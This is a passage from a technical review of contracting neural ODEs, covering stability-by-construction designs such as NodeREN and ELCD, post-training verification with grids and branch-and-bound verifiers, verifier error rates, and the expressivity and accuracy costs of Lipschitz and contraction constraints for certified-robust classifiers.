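3. Let $\Lambda$ be half the diagonal of $H_{22}$, and let $D_{11} = -\Lambda^{-1}L$, where $L$ is the part of $H_{22}$ below the diagonal.
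4. Choose any $C_1$, and set $B_1 = -P^{-1}(H_{12} + C_1^\top\Lambda)$.

Substituting these weights into the inequality gives back $H$. For example, with one state, one neuron and no inputs or biases, setting $H_{11} = H_{22} = 2$, $H_{12} = -1.6$, $P = 1$ and $C_1 = 0.8$ gives $\dot x = -x + 0.8\,\sigma(0.8x)$. The derivative of the right-hand side with respect to $x$ lies between $-1$ and $-0.36$. Gradient descent can change $X$, $Y$, $C_1$ and the parameters of $P$ freely without leaving the set of contracting models.

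An extra term $-2\omega P$ in the upper left block enforces a chosen contraction rate $\omega$. As before, the eigenvalues of $P$ determine the overshoot. A larger matrix inequality also limits the effect of the input. For two runs from the same initial state, it can guarantee

$$\int\|\Delta y\|^2\,dt \le \gamma^2\int\|\Delta u\|^2\,dt,$$

where $y$ is the model's output. This controls the total change over the run, so it suits a signal better than a classifier that reads one final state.

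Martinelli and colleagues validated NodeREN by using it to identify a nonlinear system, including from irregularly spaced measurements. They warn that numerical integration may not preserve contraction, and that the conditions for the discrete-time network don't ensure contraction in continuous time. The 2025 survey *Control-Oriented System Identification* lists NodeREN among the architectures that are contracting by design and need no constraints during training.

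### Prescribed Jacobians and changes of coordinates

NodeREN uses one constant $P$ for the whole state space. Two other designs aim for more varied vector fields. *Neural contractive dynamical systems*, which Hadi Beik-Mohammadi and colleagues introduced in 2024 for robots that learn movements from demonstrations, start from the Jacobian. A network outputs a matrix $G(x)$, the model forms $\hat J(x) = -(G^\top G + \epsilon I)$, and an integral along the line from a reference point $x_0$ produces the velocity:

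$$f(x) = f(x_0) + \int_0^1 \hat J\big(x_0 + s(x - x_0)\big)(x - x_0)\,ds.$$

If $\hat J$ were the Jacobian of $f$, the system would contract at rate $\epsilon$ in the Euclidean norm. It is the Jacobian only if each of its rows is the gradient of some function, and a general network output doesn't satisfy this. Take $x_0 = 0$, $f(x_0) = 0$ and $\hat J = -\mathrm{diag}(1 + x_2^2,\, 1)$. The integral gives

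$$f(x) = \big(-x_1(1 + x_2^2/3),\; -x_2\big).$$

At $(10, 1)$ the true Jacobian has an off-diagonal entry of $-6.7$, and its Euclidean logarithmic norm is $+2.2$ instead of $-1$. If $x_0$ is an equilibrium, the construction still guarantees that every trajectory approaches it, which is weaker than contraction. The published experiments included handwriting trajectories and a robot arm.

*Learning Neural Contracting Dynamics* (Sean Jaffe, Alexander Davydov and colleagues, 2024) introduces *extended linearised contracting dynamics*, or ELCD. It writes the vector field as $f(x) = A(x)(x - x^*)$, where the symmetric part of $A(x)$ has eigenvalues of at most $-\lambda$. The distance to $x^*$ then falls at rate $\lambda$ or faster. For pairs of trajectories, the system is guaranteed to contract in *some* metric, which may depend on the state.

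The spiral shows how little that can mean for a certified radius. It has exactly this form, with

$$A(x) = -I + \|x\|^2\begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

If we rotate each state anticlockwise by the angle $\|x\|^2/2$, the new coordinates $z$ satisfy $\dot z = -z$. The spiral therefore contracts at rate 1 in the metric that measures distance in $z$. But at radius 10 this change of coordinates stretches some small displacements about a hundredfold, which allows the large separation seen before.

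ELCD also learns such a change of coordinates, using an invertible network $\varphi$. If the system in the new coordinates contracts at rate $\lambda$ in the Euclidean norm, distances in the original coordinates satisfy

$$\|x(t) - y(t)\| \le \mathrm{Lip}(\varphi^{-1})\,\mathrm{Lip}(\varphi)\,e^{-\lambda t}\,\|x(0) - y(0)\|.$$

A robustness certificate needs numbers for both Lipschitz constants. Jaffe and colleagues tested how well the model fits motions, including handwriting trajectories and the motion of multi-link pendulums, and convergence is enough for that task.

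### Checking a trained model

If the network is unconstrained, the inequality has to be proved after training. For contraction at rate $\lambda$ in a metric $M(x)$, the inequality is the earlier matrix condition, which holds if the largest eigenvalue $h(x)$ of $J^\top M + MJ + \dot M + 2\lambda M$ is at most zero throughout a region.

The simplest method evaluates $h$ on a grid, as FI-ODE did for its own inequality on the boundary of a set. If $h$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ and every state in the region lies within $\tau$ of a grid point, then $h \le -L\tau$ at all grid points proves $h \le 0$ throughout the region. One certificate in *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (Preciado, 2026) has $L = 19.7$ and $\tau = 0.0014$, so the metric must satisfy $h \le -0.028$ at each of four million grid points.

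An *SMT solver* searches for a state that violates the inequality. If the solver proves that none exists, the inequality holds. Fitzsimmons and Liu verified neural contraction metrics this way in 2024. In their 2026 tutorial, *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, Li, Zhong and colleagues argue that such solvers typically scale poorly because they make little use of graphics processors.

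Their alternative combines bound propagation with *branch and bound*. Suppose we want to prove that $F(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 0.5x + 0.1$ is positive for $x$ between $-1$ and 1. The verifier replaces the ReLU with a line that lies below it, $ax$ for some $a$ between 0 and 1. With $a = 0$, the lower bound is $-0.5x + 0.1$, which falls to $-0.4$ at $x = 1$ and so doesn't show that $F$ is positive. Splitting the interval at 0 makes the ReLU linear on each half, so the minimum on each half is 0.1. Choosing $a = 0.5$ gives the same bound without a split. α,β-CROWN uses both splitting and the choice of slope, and can process tens of thousands of pieces at once.

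The verifier accepts only boxes, but a Lyapunov condition applies to a sublevel set. Li and colleagues therefore use the verifier to prove that, at every state in a surrounding box, either $V$ decreases fast enough or the state lies outside the band between two levels of $V$. They also require that the velocity not point outwards where the sublevel set reaches a face of the box, because a trajectory could otherwise leave the box while $V$ was still falling.

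Tolerances can weaken what such a check proves. One of the tutorial's discrete-time examples accepts $V(x_{t+1}) - 0.9V(x_t) < 10^{-6}$. If the state stays in the box, this shows that $V$ eventually falls to about $10^{-5}$, but not that it reaches zero.

The tutorial covers contraction only in discrete time. Its test compares a state $x$ with a nearby state $x + \delta$ and needs no derivatives of the dynamics. However, the verifier has to search over both $x$ and $\delta$, which doubles the number of dimensions.

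### Feeding counterexamples back into training

When a check fails, it returns states where the condition could not be proved. *Counterexample-guided synthesis* adds those states to the training data, retrains the metric and checks again until the proof succeeds or the budget runs out. The returned states do not necessarily violate the condition, since the bound may have been too loose.

Preciado tested this loop with 20 random starts per setting. The "adaptive boxes" in the table come from a verifier that splits only the pieces it can't yet verify.

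| System (dimensions) | Metric | Verifier | Runs certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed polynomial (2) | polynomial | grid, $121^2$ | 1 of 20 |
| Constructed polynomial (2) | polynomial | grid, $2001^2$ | 19 of 20 |
| Damped pendulum (2) | polynomial | grid, $401^2$ | 19 of 20 |
| Constructed polynomial (2) | six-neuron network | grid, $8001^2$ | 13 of 20 |
| Constructed polynomial (3) | polynomial | adaptive boxes | 11 of 20 |
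| Power system, states up to 0.25 (2) | six-neuron network | adaptive boxes | 20 of 20 |
| Power system, states up to 0.5 (2) | six-neuron network | adaptive boxes | 0 of 20 |
| Power system, states up to 0.75 (2) | six-neuron network | adaptive boxes | 0 of 20 |

On the coarse grid, training stopped too early because the loss reached zero at a margin of 0.05, which was too small for the proof to succeed. Raising the training margin to the level required for verification made the results worse. The metric became steeper, its Lipschitz bound grew by a factor of up to 9.9 million, and none of the 20 runs succeeded. The finer grid solved the problem with either choice of margin.

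The networks are tiny and the times short, but verification scales poorly with dimension. With the six-neuron metric, a typical round took 1.4 seconds of training and 11.3 seconds of verification. Extrapolating from the two-dimensional results, Preciado estimates that a uniform grid would need about $2.4\times10^{11}$ points in four dimensions and $4.1\times10^{17}$ in six. Adaptive boxes reduced the time for one check in two dimensions from 3.2 seconds to 0.12, though the two verifiers proved slightly different margins. In the worst case, the number of boxes also grows exponentially with dimension.

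The feedback itself showed little benefit. On the power system, training on a fixed set of samples produced as many certificates as the loop. With a box budget eight times larger, two of the loop's metrics for the middle region passed and none of the others did. These two were already valid, but the smaller budget had run out before they could be verified.

The successful cases did not need a neural metric either. The constant matrix $\mathrm{diag}(12, 1)$ certifies contraction of the two-dimensional polynomial system at the same rate of 0.4, with an overshoot of $\sqrt{12} \approx 3.5$, compared with a guaranteed 7.7 for a learned polynomial metric. Another constant matrix certifies the smallest power-system region. It makes sense to try a constant metric before training a metric.

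Li and colleagues also criticise counterexample loops, which typically require special initialisation and may produce a model that is hard to verify. *Certified training* includes the verifier's lower bound in the loss, which works because the bound is differentiable in the network's weights. On a two-dimensional quadrotor, it produced a model that was five times faster to verify.

### Global and regional guarantees

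A construction proves stability everywhere, and the proof takes almost no computation, even in high dimensions. However, it restricts the model, which may then fit the data less well. Verification works with any model but covers only the chosen region, which a trajectory can leave. Preciado's polynomial system contracts throughout the box $[-2, 2]^2$, yet a trajectory that starts at $(2, 2)$ immediately leaves through the top. The contraction theorem also requires the flow to keep a path between the two trajectories being compared inside the region. For the power system, Preciado avoids both problems by using sublevel sets of an energy function, which are forward invariant.

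Both kinds of proof concern a model, and the true system may differ from it. Suppose that the certificate has a margin of $\eta$, and that the velocity and Jacobian of the true system differ from the model's by at most $\delta_0$ and $\delta_1$. Preciado proves that contraction carries over if

$$\eta > \mu_1\delta_0 + 2b\,\delta_1,$$

where $\mu_1$ bounds how fast the metric changes and $b$ is an upper bound on its eigenvalues. In one test, a quadratic model fitted 300 noiseless samples with a typical error of only $3\times10^{-15}$. However, its velocity targets came from finite differences, which had their own error. The guaranteed bounds $\delta_0$ and $\delta_1$ were about $5\times10^{-4}$, and they used up 95% of the margin. Computing them required knowing the true equation, so a small fitting error on real data wouldn't justify the same conclusion.

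### Errors in the verifier

A proof by computer can also be wrong because of rounding or a programming mistake. Preciado's code rounds every upper bound up and every lower bound down, so rounding error cannot invalidate a positive answer. It uses ordinary floating-point arithmetic only to reject candidates.

Networks that are robust by construction are useful for testing verifiers because the correct answers are already known. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, the source of the contracting convolutional network discussed earlier, ran five verifiers on 225 such cases. The verifiers included α,β-CROWN, but none of the cases was a neural ODE.

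| Verifier | Proved robust | Wrongly called non-robust | Timeout or unknown | Error or unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

Many of the wrong answers came from numerical tolerances, for example when the perturbation radius was 99.9% of the largest safe one. An optimisation solver computed that largest radius, so labels this close to it also depend on the solver's accuracy. The labels of the 22 polynomial networks are weaker still, because they come from a numerical search that found no decision boundary inside the box.

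A verifier's errors can lead people to reject a good network or use an unsafe one. A separate test with networks known to be non-robust exposed false "robust" answers from one verifier, which the paper doesn't name. The verifier had to check several ways the classification could fail but reported only the result of the last check, so it could declare a network robust after an earlier check had found a counterexample. The developers have since fixed the bug.

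Verifiers often time out because they discard information. Take two neurons with inputs $x + 0.1$ and $-x + 0.1$, for $x$ between $-1$ and 1. Either can be inactive, but never both, because their inputs add up to 0.2. A verifier that bounds the neurons separately has to consider the impossible case in which both are inactive. On 14 networks built from such pairs, PyRAT proved all 14 robust, while α,β-CROWN proved 13, NeuralSAT 6, Marabou 2 and nnenum none.

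All five verifiers certified all 50 contracting networks, with average times from 2 to 232 seconds. The proof by construction needs only a product of Lipschitz constants, but it too relies on correct code and on weights that still meet its conditions after rounding. For NodeREN, this is easy to check after training by substituting the stored weights into the matrix inequality and confirming, with outward rounding, that all eigenvalues are still positive. The check uses a single matrix, with one row for each state and neuron, and doesn't require a search over the state space.

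## What stability constraints cost in expressivity and accuracy

A stable construction comes with a proof, but it also rules out some functions. Four limits are easy to confuse:

- Every flow map is continuous and invertible, so without extra dimensions it cannot separate a disc from a ring around it.
- A contracting flow brings all initial states together, so the output layer has to read the state after a finite time.
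- A contracting system whose vector field does not change with time cannot have two equilibria.
- A Lipschitz bound limits how much the logits can differ between nearby images.

Only the first applies to every neural ODE.

### What no flow map can do

*Augmented Neural ODEs* (Dupont, Doucet and Teh, 2019) starts with a function that sends $-1$ to 1 and 1 to $-1$. A one-dimensional flow cannot represent this function because trajectories cannot cross. A residual layer can represent it by adding $-2x$ to $x$ in one jump, which gives $-x$.

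In higher dimensions, the flow map is a *homeomorphism*, a continuous one-to-one map with a continuous inverse. If one class fills a disc and the other a ring around it, a homeomorphism of the plane keeps the disc enclosed by the ring, so no straight line can separate the classes. *Dissecting Neural ODEs* (2020) argues that vector fields that change with time can solve this task without extra dimensions, because trajectories may pass through the same place at different times. But the flow map is still a homeomorphism, so they can do this only for a finite sample of points.

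Because training uses a finite number of samples, a flow can push the disc out between neighbouring samples of the ring, as Dupont and colleagues observed. The number of times the solver evaluated the vector field nearly doubled during training.

Such a solution is also fragile. Suppose straight segments of length at most $w$ join neighbouring ring samples to form a polygon. The flow maps this polygon to a closed curve that still encloses the image of the disc's centre. Suppose also that a line separates the image of the centre from those of the ring samples, and that the gap between the centre's image and the nearest sample's image, measured perpendicular to the line, is $m$. The image of some segment must then cross the line, pass around the centre's image and return, so it is at least $2m$ long and the flow map has a Lipschitz constant of at least $2m/w$. The line is within $m/2$ of the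 image of the centre or of a ring sample, so the Lipschitz certificate gives that point a radius of at most $w/4$. For 100 evenly spaced samples on a circle of radius 1, this bound is about 0.016.

*Augmentation* removes the obstacle by adding coordinates that start at zero. For the ring, one extra coordinate $a$ is enough:

$$\dot x = 0, \qquad \dot a = \|x\|.$$

At $T = 1$, $a$ equals the distance from the origin. If the disc has radius 0.5, the threshold $a = 0.75$ separates the classes with a margin of at least 0.25. The Euclidean logarithmic norm is 1/2, so the flow map's Lipschitz constant is at most 1.65. Every sample therefore has a certified radius of at least 0.15, about ten times the limit without augmentation.

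Dupont and colleagues compared plain and augmented models with the same number of parameters. Augmentation raised test accuracy from 96.4% to 98.2% on MNIST, from 81.0% to 83.5% on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and from 53.7% to 60.6% on CIFAR-10.

*On Neural Differential Equations* (2022) also counts an affine encoder that maps the input to a larger state as augmentation. For $n$ inputs and $q$ outputs, *Embedding Capabilities of Neural ODEs* (2023) proves that $n + q$ state dimensions suffice for universality. They suffice because $x$ can stay fixed while the $q$ new coordinates start at zero and move with velocity $F(x)$, so at $T = 1$ they equal $F(x)$ for any smooth function $F$.

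### What contraction adds

Contraction restricts a classifier less than it seems to. Take any neural ODE $\dot z = f(z,t)$ whose Jacobian has a logarithmic norm of at most $L$, and let $x(t) = e^{-ct}z(t)$. Then

$$\dot x = -cx + e^{-ct}f(e^{ct}x,\, t).$$

Rescaling the state of $\dot z = f(z)$ to $x(t) = e^{-ct}z(t)$ subtracts $cI$ from the Jacobian. If $f$ has Lipschitz constant $L$, the rescaled system contracts at rate $c - L$ whenever $c > L$. Its final state is $e^{-cT}z(T)$, so multiplying the output layer's weights by $e^{cT}$ gives exactly the same logits. For a ReLU network with $f(z) = \sigma(Wz + b)$, the rescaled equation is $\dot x = -cx + \sigma(Wx + e^{-ct}b)$, which adds the leak term $-cx$ and makes the bias decay over time.

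Therefore, for every neural ODE classifier with a bounded growth rate, there is a contracting one that makes the same predictions. It also has the same certified radius, because of the cancellation described earlier.

Forgetting the initial state is therefore a numerical problem more than a problem of expressivity. At a contraction rate of 2, differences between trajectories shrink by a factor of about 22,000 by $T = 5$, and the output layer has to scale them back up. By $T = 10$ they have shrunk to $2 \times 10^{-9}$ of their initial size, and single-precision arithmetic can no longer distinguish states close to an equilibrium at 1. Zakwan and colleagues point out that training uses a finite $T$ and an adjustable contraction rate, which keeps the trajectories from all reaching the same point.

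A globally contracting vector field that does not change with time cannot have two equilibria, because contraction would require the distance between them to shrink, and that distance is constant in any norm or metric. Designs with one attracting state per class, such as SODEF, therefore cannot be globally contracting. The rescaled version of $\dot x = x - x^3$, in which the state is multiplied by $e^{-ct}$, avoids this restriction because its vector field changes with time, and the equilibria at $\pm 1$ become the moving solutions $\pm e^{-ct}$. Equilibrium networks avoid it because each image defines its own vector field.

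*Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) notes that if two training points of different classes are close together, any network that fits them must have a large Lipschitz constant nearby. A large constant need not make the classifier fragile. For example, a function that jumps halfway between two points has no finite Lipschitz constant, but it is robust to perturbations of up to half the distance between them.

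A Lipschitz bound restricts the margin. If the logit vector has Lipschitz constant 1 and two images of different classes are 0.5 apart, their margins add up to at most 0.71. If the margins are equal, each image can have a certified radius of 0.25, the largest possible for both, but a two-class softmax then assigns the correct class a probability of only 59%, so the ordinary cross-entropy loss is still high. Lipschitz networks therefore often train with a modified loss, which *Lipschitz Thinking* describes as subtracting an offset from the correct logit and dividing all logits by a temperature. A higher temperature improves certified accuracy at large radii but lowers clean accuracy.

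### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

Zakwan and colleagues write that a loss of expressivity "might be unavoidable" for robustness, and cite *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018). However, that paper proves a tradeoff between robustness and accuracy, rather than expressivity, by constructing a data distribution on which no classifier, however expressive, is both highly accurate and robust.

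For example, suppose the label $y$ is 1 or $-1$. One strong feature equals $y$ in 95% of cases and $-y$ in the rest. Another 10,000 weak features are independent Gaussians with mean $0.03y$ and standard deviation 1. The average of the weak features has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign gives the correct label 99.87% of the time. An attacker who shifts each weak feature by $-0.06y$ reverses the sign of the mean, and accuracy falls to 0.13%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature withstands any shift smaller than 1, but it is right only 95% of the time.

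No classifier can have both advantages. After the attack, an example with $y = 1$ and strong feature 1 looks exactly like an unattacked example with $y = -1$ whose strong feature is wrong. Examples with a wrong strong feature make up 5% of the data, so a classifier with 99% accuracy must classify at least 80% of them correctly. It therefore misclassifies at least 80% of the attacked examples that look like them. Across both cases, its accuracy under attack is at most 19%.

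Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, reply that common image sets do not show such a conflict. They measured the smallest infinity-norm distance between images of different classes, leaving aside a few duplicates and very noisy images:

| Dataset | From test to training images | Between training images | Usual attack size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
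| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

If all classes are at least $2r$ apart, a robust classifier exists. Let $f_i(x)$ be the distance from $x$ to class $i$, divided by $r$. The classifier predicts the class with the smallest value. For an image of class $y$, $f_y = 0$ and every other value is at least 2. Each $f_i$ has Lipschitz constant $1/r$, so a perturbation of size up to $r$ changes each value by at most 1, and no other value can fall below $f_y$. For CIFAR-10, $r$ would be 0.106, more than three times the usual attack size.

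This function needs the exact extent of every class, which no training set provides. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem concerns whole distributions, while their measurements cover finite datasets. This difference matters because samples from the distribution with 10,000 weak features would pass the same test, even though no classifier is both accurate and robust on that distribution. Even the closest of a hundred million pairs of such samples would differ by more than 4 in some feature, while the attack size is only 0.06.

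Tsipras and colleagues show that accuracy and robustness can conflict, while Yang and colleagues show that the available images do not prove that they do. Neither result settles whether a classifier can be both accurate and robust on the underlying distribution of photographs.

Poor generalisation appears to cause much of the measured loss in accuracy. Yang and colleagues found that the most robust training methods had large gaps between training and test accuracy, and that dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, narrowed the gaps for two of them. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) likewise concludes that the difficulty is learning robust classifiers that generalise. According to *Lipschitz Thinking*, doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5 points of certified accuracy. If that trend continued, gaining 20 points would require 16 times as much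 data.

### Approximation theorems under constraints

A family of networks is *universal* if it can approximate every continuous function on a closed, bounded region to any accuracy. De Marinis and colleagues prove universality for classifiers of the form $A_2\phi(A_1x + b_1) + b_2$, where $\phi$ is the time-1 flow map of $\dot u = \sigma(Au + b)$ and the state may have any dimension. With $A = I$ and equal biases, every neuron follows the same scalar equation, so the flow map acts like an activation function applied to each coordinate. By a classical theorem, a network with one hidden layer is universal unless its activation is a polynomial, and only linear scalar equations have polynomial flow maps.

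The result still holds under strict contraction if the linear layers are unconstrained. If the activation slopes lie between $\alpha > 0$ and 1, and we replace $I$ with $-aI$ for a positive $a$, each neuron contracts at a rate of at least $\alpha a$ and its flow map is still not a polynomial. De Marinis and colleagues use the similar equation $\dot u = \delta\sigma(u + \lambda)$ and bound its Lipschitz constant by $e^{\delta\alpha}$. This bound is correct for negative $\delta$, but for positive $\delta$ it should be $e^\delta$.

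Universality also holds when the norms of $A_1$ and $A_2$ are fixed and the flow is unconstrained. The proof runs the equation $\dot u = u$ before and after the main flow to supply the scaling that the fixed norms can't. For example, running it for three units of time replaces an output norm of 20, since $e^3 \approx 20$. Because this equation expands distances, the proof doesn't apply to contractive flows.

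If both the flow and the linear layers have fixed bounds, the network is not a universal approximator. For example, a network with Lipschitz constant 5 cannot approximate $10x$ on the interval from $-1$ to 1 with an error below 5. This matters for regression, but a classifier may only need the sign, and $5x$ has the same sign as $10x$.

| Model | Without contraction | With a strictly contracting flow |
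|---|---|---|
| Free flow and linear layers | universal | universal |
| Free flow, fixed linear norms | universal | not universal |
| Bounded flow, fixed linear norms | not universal | not universal |
| $n+q$ dimensions, free output layer | universal | universal, if the field may change with time |

The last entry follows from the contracting twin.

*Lipschitz Thinking* reports a 2025 theorem by Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb that residual ReLU networks with a total Lipschitz constant of 1 can approximate every single-output function with the same constant. The proof mainly uses a version of the Stone–Weierstrass theorem that applies to a family of functions if the family is closed under maxima and minima and can match any two values that the Lipschitz constraint allows. It is an open question whether the result also holds for functions with several outputs.

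A classifier can avoid the open case by using one scalar network per class. The difference of two 1-Lipschitz functions has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2, compared with $\sqrt 2$ for a jointly bounded logit vector, so the guaranteed radius for a given margin is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt 2$. The class distances in Yang and colleagues' proof are 1-Lipschitz scalar functions when measured in Euclidean distance. Non-expansive residual networks can therefore approximate the robust classifier that Yang and colleagues prove exists, although finding it from limited data is harder.

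Celledoni and colleagues show that composing short flows of expanding, contracting and sphere-preserving vector fields can approximate any flow map. This works because every continuously differentiable vector field is the sum of a gradient and a field that preserves spheres around the origin, and a network can approximate the gradient as a sum of an expanding and a contracting field. In two or more dimensions, such compositions can also approximate maps that are not invertible, if large errors on a small part of the region are acceptable. The disc that squeezes through a narrow gap in the ring is an example. The proof allows unlimited expansion, so it does not carry over to networks that must be 1-Lipschitz.

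Hamiltonian networks lose no expressivity if the state dimension doubles. With $H(z,p) = p^\top f(z)$, the first half of the state follows $\dot z = f(z)$ for any chosen $f$. However, a Hamiltonian flow cannot contract.

### Accuracy as the growth rate falls

De Marinis and colleagues measured directly how much stability constraints reduce accuracy on MNIST. Their unconstrained network is the one discussed earlier, whose exponent of 4.65 gives the bound of 104.6 times the norm of the input layer. For each of the other networks, they chose a target exponent $\delta$, made the minimal weight change described earlier, and retrained. Accuracies are percentages, and the attack is FGSM.

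| Exponent | Bound for the flow | Clean | Shift 0.06 | Shift 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.65 (unconstrained) | 104.6 | 97.67 | 49.54 | 6.20 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 97.67 | 50.03 | 6.23 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 97.65 | 69.03 | 15.35 |
| 0 | 1 | 96.83 | 82.63 | 38.40 |
| −0.4 | 0.67 | 95.71 | 82.42 | 45.82 |
| −1 | 0.37 | 93.14 | 77.50 | 41.15 |
| −2 | 0.14 | 90.29 | 73.92 | 41.83 |

Reducing the exponent from 4.65 to 1 makes the bound 38 times smaller and lowers clean accuracy by 0.02 points, so much of the original bound was unnecessary for the task. Reducing it from 4.65 to 2 makes the certified radius for a given margin 14 times larger but hardly changes accuracy under attack, which suggests that the fastest possible growth occurred away from the images.

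When the exponent is negative, clean accuracy falls quickly, and stronger contraction eventually hurts accuracy under attack too. De Marinis and colleagues call the trade-off "inevitable", citing a study of inverse problems (reconstructing images from measurements). Their architecture may explain part of the loss. In the paper's examples, the activation has slope 0.1 on one side and 1 on the other. To guarantee an exponent of $-2$ even where all slopes are 0.1, the network needs $\mu_2(A) \le -20$. Where all slopes are 1, distances then shrink to at most $2 \times 10^{-9}$ of their initial value by $T = 1$, and an output layer of norm 1 cannot restore them. A leak term would contract distances much more evenly.

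The theory also bounds the damage before retraining. If $\Delta$ is the weight change and $C$ the largest length that the original state reaches, the output changes by at most

$$C\,\|\Delta\|\,\frac{e^\delta - 1}{\delta},$$

or $C\|\Delta\|$ when $\delta = 0$. De Marinis and colleagues prove a lower bound as well, but it holds only for inputs that satisfy a condition on the angle between the change in the state and the effect of $\Delta$.

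Unconstrained training does not keep exponents small, even when the task is easy. A four-neuron network that perfectly separated two crescents of points had an exponent of 8.45, which allows distances to grow by a factor of about 4,700.

### Where continuous-depth models stand

The strongest certified classifiers in the wider literature are discrete networks with a Lipschitz bound on every layer. *Lipschitz Thinking* does not rank them, because the best choice depends on memory, computing budget and the radius to certify. In its example of one CIFAR-10 image, an ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2 that falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07, while a 1-Lipschitz network has a certified radius of 0.24.

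Recent gains have come from scale and data as well as better layers. LipNeXt (2026) extends the approach to billion-parameter models. Adding synthetic training images has raised certified accuracy by up to 8 points. Transformers lag behind because the standard attention layer has no finite Lipschitz constant, and none has been certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

Neural ODEs are represented in this comparison mainly by their discretisations. The review lists two such residual designs, convex potential layers and a later variant called SLL, but no model that solves a differential equation at test time. The clearest certified result for a neural ODE is still FI-ODE's 42.27% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a Euclidean radius of 0.141. Comparable certificates for continuous-time models appear to be missing for datasets with many more classes.

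Certified accuracies also depend on correct code. *Lipschitz Thinking* describes a formal verification project that found exploitable errors in the reference implementation of GloRo, a method for training certified networks. In one demonstration, the software certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at radius 1.58, although attacks found adversarial examples within that radius. Such errors often come from stopping the power method early, which underestimates the Lipschitz constant and makes the certified radius too large.

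### Ways to reduce the cost

*Regional contraction* requires the inequality to hold only in the parts of the state space that the data occupy, and separate regions may have separate equilibria. The equation $\dot x = x - x^3$ contracts at rate 0.47 or faster wherever $x \ge 0.7$, and also wherever $x \le -0.7$. Trajectories cannot leave either region, but the guarantee does not cover initial states between them. One of the penalties that Zakwan and colleagues propose also acts locally, only at the states that training images visit. Their experiments used the penalty on convolution filters instead, so they do not show how much the local one reduces accuracy. A certificate based on regional contraction would also have to prove that every perturbed trajectory stays where the inequality holds.

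A learned metric permits stronger one-way connections between neurons, as in the earlier linear example with $-1$ on the diagonal and a single off-diagonal entry of 10. If we replace the 10 with $s$, the unweighted Euclidean test fails for $s \ge 2$. A suitable weight still proves contraction, but the resulting bound in the original norm has an overshoot factor above $s/2$. This overshoot can be acceptable if the task needs steep functions.

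Extra dimensions remove the topological obstacle, and they add little work to the proof if the network is stable by construction. They add more work to verification after training, because grids and branch-and-bound searches grow quickly with dimension.

Mixing expanding and contracting layers is a more flexible way to keep a network stable. If one flow expands distances at a rate of at most $L$ for a time $t_1$ and another contracts them at rate $\mu$ for a time $t_2$, the combination is non-expansive when $Lt_1 \le \mu t_2$. In Celledoni and colleagues' toy task, the median accuracy of the alternating networks was one point below that of networks built only from fields that may expand. Without constraints, their architecture came close to 90% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. For the robust version, they left the layers that increase the number of channels unconstrained, which made training less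 sensitive to the chosen margin. The Lipschitz constant must then include the norms of those layers, and any increase in these norms reduces the certified radius unless the margin also grows.
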